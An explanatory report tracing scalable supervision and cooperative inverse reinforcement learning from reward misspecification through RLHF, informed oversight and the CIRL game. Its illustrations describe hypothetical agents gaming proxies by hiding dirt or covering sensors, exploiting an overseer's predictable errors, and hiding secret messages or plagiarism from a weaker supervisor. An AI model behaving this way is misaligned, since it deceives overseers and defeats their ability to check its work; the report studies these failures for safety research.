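# Scalable supervision of learning systems and its relation to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

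## How machines were taught goals before 2016

Scalable supervision is the problem of training a machine to do what people want when human evaluation is scarce, expensive or weaker than the machine. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working towards a shared goal that only the person knows at the start. Two papers introduced these ideas in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed scalable supervision among five practical problems in preventing accidents with learning systems. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offered CIRL as a formal definition of what it would take for a machine's values to match a person's. Both papers built on earlier work about how to give a machine a goal, most of it in reinforcement learning, a branch of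 machine learning.

### A robot that cleans an office

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems they discuss with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office using ordinary tools, and the same example can illustrate the basics of reinforcement learning.

At any moment the office is in some *state*: where the robot stands, where the dirt lies, how full the bin is. The robot takes an *action*, such as moving left or switching on the vacuum, and the office passes into a new state, partly by chance, since someone may walk in with muddy shoes. A *reward function*, R, gives a number to each state or action. A *policy* is a rule that says what the robot does in each state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

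V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The technical name for the whole set-up is a Markov decision process. One more quantity matters later on. Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible ever after. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q.

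Nothing in this machinery checks whether the reward function is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again repeatedly. Suppose the robot earns one point per piece of dirt, the room holds three pieces, and γ is 0.9. A robot that collects all three and stops earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that then alternates between dumping one piece and collecting it again earns about 6.16. The training algorithm has made no error, because the second policy is better under the reward it was given.

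The designer can try again and reward a clean floor. But if the robot's own camera measures how clean the floor is, the robot can get a perfect score by covering the camera. In another example, from Amodei and colleagues, a designer notices that a robot usually cleans better when it uses more bleach, and so rewards bleach use. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. Bleach use is a *proxy*, an easily measured signal that stands in for what people care about, and it tracked the goal only as long as nobody was optimising it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A reward can also fail because it leaves something out. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path.

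Even a careful engineer may struggle to write a good reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004) illustrate this with driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off many factors, including following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and a mild preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could specify those weights with confidence. The goal may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness") and still be very hard to state as a function of where the cars are. They report that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

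### Showing and judging

People who cannot write a reward function can still teach a machine by demonstrating the task or by judging the machine's attempts, either rating each one or comparing two.

Demonstrating and judging behaviour make different demands on the teacher. To give a demonstration, the teacher must be able to do the task, with a body similar enough to the machine's for the example to transfer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, whose behaviour people cannot easily demonstrate. To judge, the teacher only needs to recognise good behaviour on sight. Ratings can still be awkward to give because the teacher has to keep to a consistent scale, and the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that for many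 tasks people find it more natural to rank behaviours against each other.

All of these methods depend on a person who can recognize good work. Demonstration requires more of that person, and it led to the first mathematical theory of how to infer a goal.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning ordinarily looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, defined the inverse problem, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in which the learner must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising. The learner has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Ramachandran and Amir restate this definition in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

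The main reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour is that a reward transfers to new situations better than a policy does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) traces this argument to Russell as well. For example, the goal of clean floors still applies after somebody rearranges the furniture in an office, when a list of movements learned there would no longer work. Russell was also interested in models of human and animal behaviour for their own sake.

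Andrew Ng and Russell followed with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They worked out the complete set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is large, which has remained a difficulty for the field. The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. It also contains rescaled copies of the true reward, since doubling every reward changes no decision.

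Those cases are harmless or easy to exclude. The troublesome cases are rewards that differ in substance but all fit what the learner has seen. Someone who goes to the office kitchen first every evening may care most about the kitchen, or may be fetching the bucket. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the agent keeps returning to one state, from which it sometimes moves by chance to one of two others. The first state may be the valuable one, or the agent may return to it for another chance of reaching a valuable one. More varied observations would distinguish some of these explanations, though later work proved that behaviour alone does not determine a goal.

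Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the possible rewards. They picked the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward and allows the problem to be solved quickly as a linear program. But the heuristic is a convention, and there is no particular reason why the demonstrator's actual reward should be the one with the widest margin.

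Abbeel and Ng found a way to train a policy without knowing the true reward. They described each state by a list of features φ, such as the car's lane and its distance from the next car, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ, with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. If the learner's totals are within a small distance ε of the expert's, their values differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one, so the learner doesn't need to know the true weights. The algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the weights for which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on those weights and repeats both steps until the margin falls below ε.

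Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a simulated car on a highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which avoids collisions, and "nasty", which hits as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five. From the nasty demonstration, it learned a positive weight on collisions, and its score on the collision feature was 0.133, compared with the human driver's 0.117. For the nice style, both scores were practically zero. Nobody had written a true reward for any style, so they had to judge success by looking at the driving and comparing feature totals.

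The guarantee holds only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstration, so it gives up some of the transfer to new environments that made rewards attractive. A policy that matches the expert to within ε is also not much better than the expert, which is fine for driving but much less useful for a task that no available person does well.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. But people get distracted and make mistakes, and if the learner assumes optimality, one mistake can rule out the true goal. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward from a policy always requires some assumption about how the two are related. This assumption is the learner's *human model*.

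Ramachandran and Amir supplied a more forgiving one. They assumed that people choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best. Write θ for the hidden parameter that fixes the person's goal. Then

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(action; θ))

where "∝" means that one divides by the sum over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) expresses how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person acts at random. As β grows, the person comes closer to always taking the best action. This is the *noisy-rationality* model.

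With it, a robot can treat each human action as evidence and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose the cleaning robot is unsure whether the office manager cares mainly about floors or mainly about desks, and starts with a probability of 0.3 for floors and 0.7 for desks. The manager has ten spare minutes and mops. If floors matter most, mopping is worth 2 and tidying desks is worth 1. If desks matter most, the two values swap. With β = 1,

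P(mop | floors) = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

P(mop | desks) = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27

P(floors | mop) = (0.3 × 0.73) / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27) ≈ 0.54

The robot's estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.54, and then to 0.76 if the manager mops again the next day. These figures depend heavily on β, which measures how reliable the robot assumes the manager to be. If the robot assumed a very reliable manager, with β = 3, its estimate would reach 0.90 after the first mopping. With β = 0, it would stay at 0.3 however often the manager mopped.

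Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot still unsure of the goal minimises its expected loss by acting on the average of the candidate rewards, each weighted by its probability. Before the manager mopped, tidying desks had an average value of 1.7 and mopping 1.3, so a robot choosing between the same two jobs would have tidied. With β = 1, the averages after the manager mops once are about 1.46 and 1.54, so the robot mops. A single noisy observation changed its choice, although it is still nearly as likely to be wrong as right about the goal.

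Ramachandran and Amir's model also assumes that the expert is trying to maximise reward, is not experimenting, and does not change policy over time or in response to earlier events. It does not cover a manager who mops slowly to show the robot how.

### Learning from comparisons

The same exponential formula reappears in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which Christiano and colleagues brought to its modern form in 2017. Researchers had trained machines on human ratings and rankings for years before that, mostly on small tasks. The obstacle was cost. A large learning system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can sit and score all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore used human judgement to train a substitute for the human, in a loop of three processes that run side by side:

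1. The machine acts, and people see pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. They say which clip is better, or that the two are equal, or that they cannot tell.
2. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those answers. It gives every moment of a clip a number, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the clips' totals. This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β = 1. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.
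3. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the machine to score well on the reward model.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the machine's interactions with its environment. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough for the machine to learn most of the simulated-robot tasks and Atari games tested. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a good written reward. However, the machine now optimises a learned proxy, which can be flawed like any other proxy. Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting fresh comparisons during training to stop the machine from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

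In 2026 RLHF is a standard part of training language models, but it is no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it alongside two others. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, for instance against a known solution, so developers can again write the reward themselves, which is easy in these domains. For open-ended work, developers write a rubric, and another AI model judges each criterion and combines the results into a score. The reward is then only as reliable as that model's judgments. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied training on checkable answers in a simplified setting and found that it works only if the model already produces the desired behaviour often enough for the reward to pick it out. People still contribute to training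 as well, and OpenAI lists material from users and human trainers among the training data for GPT-5.6, one of its 2026 models.

### The question

Scalable supervision addresses the problem that people lack the time or ability to judge what a machine has done. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) deals with machines that aren't given the person's goal. It lets the person teach the machine, whereas in classical IRL the machine only observes an expert. It isn't obvious how scalable supervision and CIRL fit together, and there are at least three possible answers.

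Scalable supervision and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning may be the same problem. In both, a machine has to pursue a goal using only limited evidence from people about what that goal is, and a full solution to either would solve the other.

Scalable supervision may instead be the problem, and CIRL one method for solving it. CIRL should then be judged by how well it solves that problem compared with other methods, such as RLHF.

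Scalable supervision and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning may instead address two separate parts of the larger task of getting machines to do what people want. A cleaning robot might know exactly what its manager wants and still hide dirt behind a cabinet, because its training rewarded whatever passed inspection. Or it might work under a manager who inspects every corner and still throw out a stack of papers, because it had never learned that they mattered. If these are different failures, fixing one might not fix the other.

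## Scalable supervision: goals that are too costly to check

The office manager in the earlier examples can recognise good cleaning, but a thorough inspection takes hours. A robot in training may clean the office thousands of times, so the manager cannot thoroughly inspect every attempt. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a series of essays on this problem between 2014 and 2016. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which includes much of what he proposed in the essays.

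### Ratings instead of goals

Christiano began with an agent that acts on a person's approval. Before acting, the agent estimates how highly that person, the *overseer*, would rate each available action after considering it at length, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Nobody has to write down a long-term goal. Christiano also expected such an agent to fail gracefully. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent does sloppy work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it very effectively. However, the agent takes only actions that look good to the overseer, so a chess program of this kind plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

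An early system of this type is the 2009 TAMER framework, in which a learner pursues a person's short-term approval. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues mention it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Considering an action at length is the time-consuming part of supervision. Davey (2016), in *Supervising AI Growth*, quotes Christiano as saying that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. At three hours per decision, reviewing ten minutes of such decisions would take 1,800 hours, about a year of full-time work.

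The newsletter issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* summarises alternatives that Christiano considered. The machine could imitate the overseer, or infer the overseer's goal by inverse reinforcement learning. But a machine that can't do everything the overseer does may end up in situations that the overseer's examples didn't cover, and behave strangely there. Having the overseer rate the machine's own actions avoids this problem but takes far more of the overseer's time. Christiano hoped to save some of that time by having the machine learn from unrated actions as well.

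### The problem as stated in 2016

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but the machine explores dangerously or meets situations unlike its training. Scalable supervision falls between these cases. The designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by a method such as asking a person about a particular case, but doing so takes too many resources to repeat often. The machine has to extrapolate from a few samples and may do it badly. Amodei and colleagues call this problem "scalable supervision" in their abstract and mostly "scalable oversight" in the body of the paper, with no difference in meaning.

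For the cleaning robot, the right objective might be how happy the user would be after closely inspecting the result for a few hours. During training, the designer has to use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The difference between these signals and the objective makes other problems worse. For example, a check for visible dirt misses a broken vase or dirt under the rug, which a careful inspector would penalize.

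Some parts of an objective can be checked only occasionally. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw out a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would test this, but nobody wants to answer that question after every cleaning. Human oversight is also hard to supply when machines learn by trial and error. Having a person approve risky actions beforehand is an obvious safeguard, but the machine may try too many actions, or act too quickly, for a person to check them.

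### Learning from a few labels

The main proposal in *Concrete Problems* is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, which Amodei and colleagues drew largely from one of Christiano's essays. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only in that the agent sees its reward in just a small fraction of time steps or episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at the task. The agent's performance still depends on the reward in every episode, including those where it didn't see the reward.

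The agent may see rewards, or *labels*, on random episodes, or it may request them where they would help most. Amodei and colleagues found the version with requests more interesting, and set the goal of keeping both the number of requests and the training time low. In an example from Davey's article, a phone interrupts its owner's call with a calendar alert, which is unlike anything it has done before. It sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, who asks the owner how the interruption felt, and the answer guides the phone in similar cases.

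An agent that requests labels has to recognise which cases are unclear. Taylor and colleagues treat this as a separate research problem and describe a framework with a guarantee, called KWIK ("knows what it knows"). The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far, acts when all the remaining rules agree, and asks a person when they disagree. Suppose the cleaning robot has two candidate rules: throw out anything on the floor, or throw out only food packaging. Under both rules, the robot should throw out a candy wrapper on the floor, so it does. The rules disagree about a phone on the floor, so the robot asks, and the answer eliminates one of them. If one of k candidate rules is correct, the robot asks at most k − 1 questions, because each answer eliminates at least one rule. The guarantee does not hold if none of the candidates is correct, and Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient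 algorithms only for simple families of rules.

Most episodes have no label. An agent could ignore them, but it would learn very slowly. Amodei and colleagues wanted it to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label, and they suggested several approaches. One is to train a model to predict the reward and apply it to the unlabelled episodes, giving those predictions less weight. Christiano and colleagues did something close to this a year later, with human comparisons in place of rewards. Unlabelled episodes also contain information about how the world works. For example, a robot can learn that mopping leaves the floor wet without anyone rating the mopping.

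The agent also needs to find proxies that predict the reward, and to learn when they are valid. The cleaning robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" is a useful substitute for a detailed evaluation, and later that looking for visible dirt takes even less effort. Amodei and colleagues proposed testing this on Atari games. The agent would receive a handful of direct rewards and otherwise rely on the score displayed on the screen. Experimenters could then make the proxy less trustworthy, for instance by giving the agent a way to change the displayed score without changing the real one. They suggested starting with even simpler control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes.

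Later researchers took up the idea for ordinary engineering reasons. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* is about robots that keep learning after deployment, when the reward may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as an object's position or the user's emotional state. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, apply semi-supervised learning to tasks in which rewards are extremely rare. Their problem is slightly different, because most moments in these tasks do earn nothing, whereas a robot that nobody inspected may have done very well or very badly.

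### What an inspection budget buys

A proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it follows the true objective. The following example, including its numbers, was invented for this report.

A robot cleans an office 10,000 times. A cheap sensor scores every cleaning, giving higher scores when less dirt is visible, and a person inspects 100 randomly chosen cleanings in detail. The designer wants to know the robot's average true score, where the true score is the one a detailed inspection would give. Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ. If the designer uses only the inspections, the estimate has a variance of 1/100 and so a standard error of 0.10.

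The sensor allows the designer to correct for luck in the choice of cleanings. If the 100 inspected cleanings have lower sensor scores than the 10,000 do on average, their true scores are probably low too, so the designer raises the estimate by ρ times the difference. The variance becomes

(1 − ρ²)/100 + ρ²/10,000

The left term comes from what the sensor misses, which only the 100 inspections can measure. The right term comes from what the sensor captures, which it measures at every cleaning. With ρ = 0.9, the variance is 0.19/100 + 0.81/10,000, or about 0.002, and the standard error is about 0.045. Without the sensor, the designer would need about 505 inspections to get the same precision. More cleanings would add little, because even an unlimited number would make the data equivalent to only about 526 inspections.

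Suppose the designer trains the robot to score well on the sensor. The robot learns to push dirt under cabinets, which raises its score without removing any dirt, and the correlation falls to 0.3. The same amount of data is now worth about 110 inspections, barely more than the 100 the person carried out. If the designer doesn't notice and keeps correcting by a factor of 0.9, the data are worth only about 79 inspections, and it would be better to discard the sensor readings.

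The designer can discover the change only by continuing to inspect. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in practice and had to keep collecting human comparisons throughout training. So a good proxy can make a small inspection budget much more effective, but training against the proxy tends to erode that benefit.

### Why rare checks might reward openness

Amodei and colleagues suggest that semi-supervised reinforcement learning could encourage an agent to be open about its work. The agent's performance depends on the true reward in every episode, but it rarely sees that reward, so it benefits from any easily obtained signal that predicts it. If a robot hides a mess under the rug, the user may be pleased, but that reaction no longer predicts the true reward. The robot has gained nothing and lost a source of information, so it would do better to leave the mess in view or ask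 the user.

This argument is attractive, but it requires that the detailed inspection include a look under the rug and that the training method aim at the unseen reward. A designer in a hurry might instead reward the robot according to the sensor's score whenever nobody inspects. If a person inspects one cleaning in a hundred, and the robot gains one point each time it hides dirt without getting caught, then the penalty for getting caught must exceed 99 points to make hiding dirt a losing strategy on average. Amodei and colleagues presented the argument only as a possibility and proposed no experiment to test it directly.

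### Hints and delegation

*Concrete Problems* proposes two other ways to supervise a system with little human attention. In *distant supervision*, people describe the system's decisions in aggregate or give rough hints, rather than evaluating each decision. Researchers had already done this for language software. A user might tell a program that sentences contain at least one noun on average, or write a rule that produces many unreliable labels at once. An office manager could similarly tell the robot that staff lose about one item a month because it is thrown away. Such hints are harder to use with an agent than with a fixed collection of sentences, because the agent's behaviour changes the data it later learns from.

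*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* divides the work among several agents. A top-level agent makes a small number of abstract decisions, such as "clean the kitchen", and hands each to a sub-agent, which may delegate parts of it further. People need to reward only the top-level agent, and only occasionally, because it doesn't have to learn physical skills such as mopping. The sub-agents get frequent artificial rewards from the level above them.

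Amodei and colleagues considered this kind of delegation especially promising. They also noted that a sub-agent's actions may not serve the top-level agent's goal, just as the top-level agent's actions may not serve the person's. Delegation therefore reduces the number of judgments people have to make, but it creates a new supervision problem at every level.

### When the overseer can't tell

All of these methods treat the detailed evaluation as correct. Christiano's essays also dealt with a case in which it isn't, because the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows. The problem of rewarding the agent correctly in this case is called *informed oversight*.

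Some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, so an overseer may miss them even if it is much more intelligent than the system it supervises. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. It could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The person judging it could recognise the plagiarism with both books side by side, but wouldn't know which book to look for.

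In *Informed oversight*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) states the problem more formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A, which produces an output y. The output's real value to B is U(y), and B gives A a reward B(y). A has the right incentive if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict which way B's estimate is wrong. If A can predict the errors, it can get more reward by exploiting them than by doing good work.

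B's greater intelligence does not guarantee efficiency, because A may have had thoughts that B did not. Suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle and gives B part of the solution. B wants to reward partial solutions that can be completed. B can solve Sudoku puzzles too, but most of the solutions B finds will not match A's partial solution, so B can't tell whether it can be completed.

In another of jessicat's examples, A draws pictures of cats and B wants pictures without secret messages in them. If B can't tell which pictures contain messages, B has to give both kinds the same reward. Giving B more time doesn't help much, at least if A has encrypted the message well.

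Researchers saw two obvious remedies. B could look at A's reasoning as well as its output, which would give B access to A's information, but B would have to understand how A works inside. Or A could submit a report along with each action. For a novel, the report might list the books it draws on. Taylor and colleagues credit this idea to Christiano and raise two difficulties. Training has to reward an informative report even when the report lowers the novel's score. Also, a list of books exposes plagiarism but not hidden messages, so the overseer needs a form of report that also covers offences nobody has thought of.

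Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's essays in *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, called this gap in information the strongest argument for making machines' reasoning transparent. The argument seems right to the extent that the missing information is inside the machine. Transparency helps less when the overseer can see all the reasoning but cannot follow it.

### From cost to competence

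Taylor and colleagues distinguished informed oversight from the scalable oversight problem in *Concrete Problems*. They used "scalable oversight" for the problem of expensive feedback and "informed oversight" for the problem of overseeing systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, even if feedback is cheap. "Scalable oversight" later came to cover both, so separate names are helpful. In the *cost version* of scalable supervision, the supervisor could judge the work, but doing so often would be too expensive. In the *competence version*, the supervisor could not judge it reliably even with ample time.

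Davey uses chess to illustrate the difference. An amateur who studies a better player's move for a few minutes won't understand it, but may after a few hours of working through the alternatives, so the difficulty is the time it takes to check. The same amateur may criticise a move by a computer that has mastered the game and find out later that the move was right. Christiano's answer in the interview was that evaluators would eventually need help from other AI systems.

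The two versions also call for different statistics. More inspections solve the cost version but don't correct a systematic error in the inspectors' ratings. In the cleaning example, suppose the inspectors never look under the cabinets and overrate the average cleaning by 0.2. Inspecting all 10,000 cleanings would cut the standard error to 0.01, but the estimate would still be 0.2 too high.

The difference between the cost version and the competence version affects how scalable supervision compares with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the cost version, human judgments are scarce but sound evidence about the goal, so a machine that is good at inferring goals would need fewer of them. In the competence version, the judgments are unreliable evidence, and a machine that treats them as reliable may become confident of the wrong goal.

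Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, used "scalable supervision" in the cost sense in the list of research topics for its AI fellowship, which names it among the desirable properties of any method for learning rewards. If a system learns about a complex objective mainly from human data, it should use those data efficiently, because they are expensive. Feedback on the system's own actions is especially expensive, since people can only give it after the system has acted. Open Philanthropy also mentions that people may not understand a system's behaviour well enough to judge it, but lists this separately, under the difficulties of learning from human feedback.

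By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the expense of supervision to the capability of the AI being supervised. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites *Concrete Problems* for the term "scalable oversight" but leaves expense out of the definition. It uses the term for the supervision of AI that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. Supervision can take the form of labels, rewards or critiques, and it has to remain effective after models reach roughly human-level performance. The paper includes cases in which a model knows things its supervisors don't, or deliberately misleads them, so the term also covers informed oversight.

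In 2026, scalable supervision usually means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) describes the field's question as how a weaker supervisor can reliably judge a stronger system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Amodei and colleagues with the question of how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluators, although they defined the problem in terms of expense.

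Scalable supervision is still partly a problem of limited review time because AI agents now produce so much work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons why human supervision is hard to scale: an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the 2016 and 2022 definitions and reports finding no literature on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research produces. A reviewer might be able to understand any single experiment but not have time to read most of them.

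## The CIRL game of 2016

Research on scalable supervision starts with a person judging what a machine has done, whereas CIRL starts with a person acting while a machine watches. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all at the University of California, Berkeley, released their paper on CIRL in June 2016. Two of them had helped to create ordinary IRL, which they now thought was the wrong model for a robot meant to help someone.

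### Two complaints about IRL

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to the simplest use of IRL, in which a robot infers a person's reward function and then adopts it as its own.

The obvious problem with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) directly is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. IRL can infer from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but nobody needs a robot that wants coffee for itself. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. It should make the coffee while the person is washing. This is easily fixed by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and having it use what it sees only to find out what that reward is.

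The second complaint is harder to deal with. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching, but efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee quickly never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot that has stood too long on the hot plate. A good teacher would show both, and a good pupil would ask what the steam button does and try making a pot. IRL doesn't model this teaching or the pupil's questions and attempts. If the person went to the cupboard only to show the robot the spare coffee, IRL would have to treat the detour as something the person enjoyed.

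### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modelled the human and the robot as two players in one game. A CIRL game consists of:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world passes from state s to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ
- Θ, the set of possible values of a hidden parameter θ, which fixes the human's reward function
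- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ
- γ, the discount factor

Without the second player and θ, the CIRL game would be the Markov decision process used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the aim was to extend that model as little as possible. He described CIRL as the simplest case of a wider family called *assistance games*, which also includes the off-switch game, in which a person may want to turn off a robot.

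The office manager from the earlier examples can play a round. The manager cares mainly about floors or mainly about desks, and both players know that the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. At the start, chance settles θ. The manager learns that it is "floors", and the robot does not. Then:

1. Both players look at the office. The floor is muddy and the desks are cluttered.
2. Each chooses an action. The manager mops. The robot goes by the prior and tidies a desk.
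3. Both receive the same reward, calculated with the true θ. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, since these would give θ away.
4. Each player sees what the other did, and the robot updates its belief about θ.
5. The office passes into a new state and the next round begins.

How much the robot learns in step 4 depends on what the manager would have done under the other goal. Under the noisy-rationality formula, seeing the manager mop once raised the probability of "floors" only from 0.3 to 0.54. In CIRL, the manager's policy is part of the solution. If the manager mops only when floors matter most, and the robot expects this, seeing the manager mop once makes the robot certain of the goal.

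A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the optimal pair has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the possible values of θ. Without being instructed to, the human teaches and the robot learns to the extent that this raises their shared reward. Earlier research on optimal teaching studied how to choose examples that make a learner learn fast, with fast learning as the objective, whereas a CIRL human teaches the robot only what would change its actions. An earlier model of assistance, by Fern and others, also had a helper that was unsure of a person's goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment and so gave them no reason to teach.

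Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare CIRL with the *principal–agent problem* in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has other interests. The CIRL robot has no other interests, so it can go wrong only because it doesn't know θ. A designer who could write down the right reward function could program it in. Assuming that the robot has no other interests makes the mathematics much cleaner, but it means CIRL starts with a machine whose objective is already to serve the person. Much of the need for supervision comes from having to give a trained system that objective.

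### What the players know

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Asked on the AXRP podcast how realistic this was, Hadfield-Menell said it depends on what θ stands for. It may well be constant if it stands for what a person would want overall, in a moral philosopher's sense, but he doubted that anyone knows it. If θ is instead what someone feels like having today, the person probably knows it, but it will be different tomorrow. Hadfield-Menell and others later modelled people who are still finding out what they like, such as a visitor from a society without tea or coffee. A robot would be wrong to treat the visitor's first choice of drink as a settled preference.

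"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also assumes that both players see the whole state and each other's actions. A manager in this game would always notice dirt under the cabinet and know whether the robot put it there. This assumption rules out many of the failures that worry researchers on supervision, and some later models drop it.

Finally, both players know the prior, and each knows that the other knows it. One reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that published the paper and its reviews, found this strange because the human presumably just has a goal. The reviewer suggested reading the prior as the robot's initial belief.

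Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that research on assistance games lacked a rigorous way to choose a prior, and that many failures come from considerations missing from the set Θ. In his example, Facebook's recommender system has measures of how much people engage with the site but none of how much they regret it. Evidence can correct a prior that gives the true goal too low a probability, but if no candidate reward function in Θ includes regret, the robot will never learn that regret matters, however long it watches people.

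### From two players to one planner

Planning for two players with different information is usually extremely hard, because each has to reason about what the other has seen and believes. The general problem is known as a decentralised POMDP, and general algorithms for it take time that grows doubly exponentially with the problem's size. A CIRL game is easier because only the human has private information, a single fact θ that the human learns at the start.

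Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the game into a problem with one decision-maker. They introduced a coordinator who sees only what both players see, and so does not see θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "mop if you care about floors, tidy if you care about desks", which the human applies to the true θ. The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single agent cannot see the full state and acts on its beliefs about it.

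Each hidden state in the POMDP combines s and θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. An office with 1,000 states and two possible goals would have 2,000 hidden states. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward, so solving the POMDP also solves the game. In a general decentralised POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything that each player has privately observed so far.

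One NIPS reviewer thought the proof was either wrong or unclear. The robot has to be able to imitate the coordinator, and the reviewer objected that the coordinator also issues rules for the human. Hadfield-Menell (2021) answers this objection with the proof in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. He explains that the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can work out the coordinator's whole decision and carry out one half of it.

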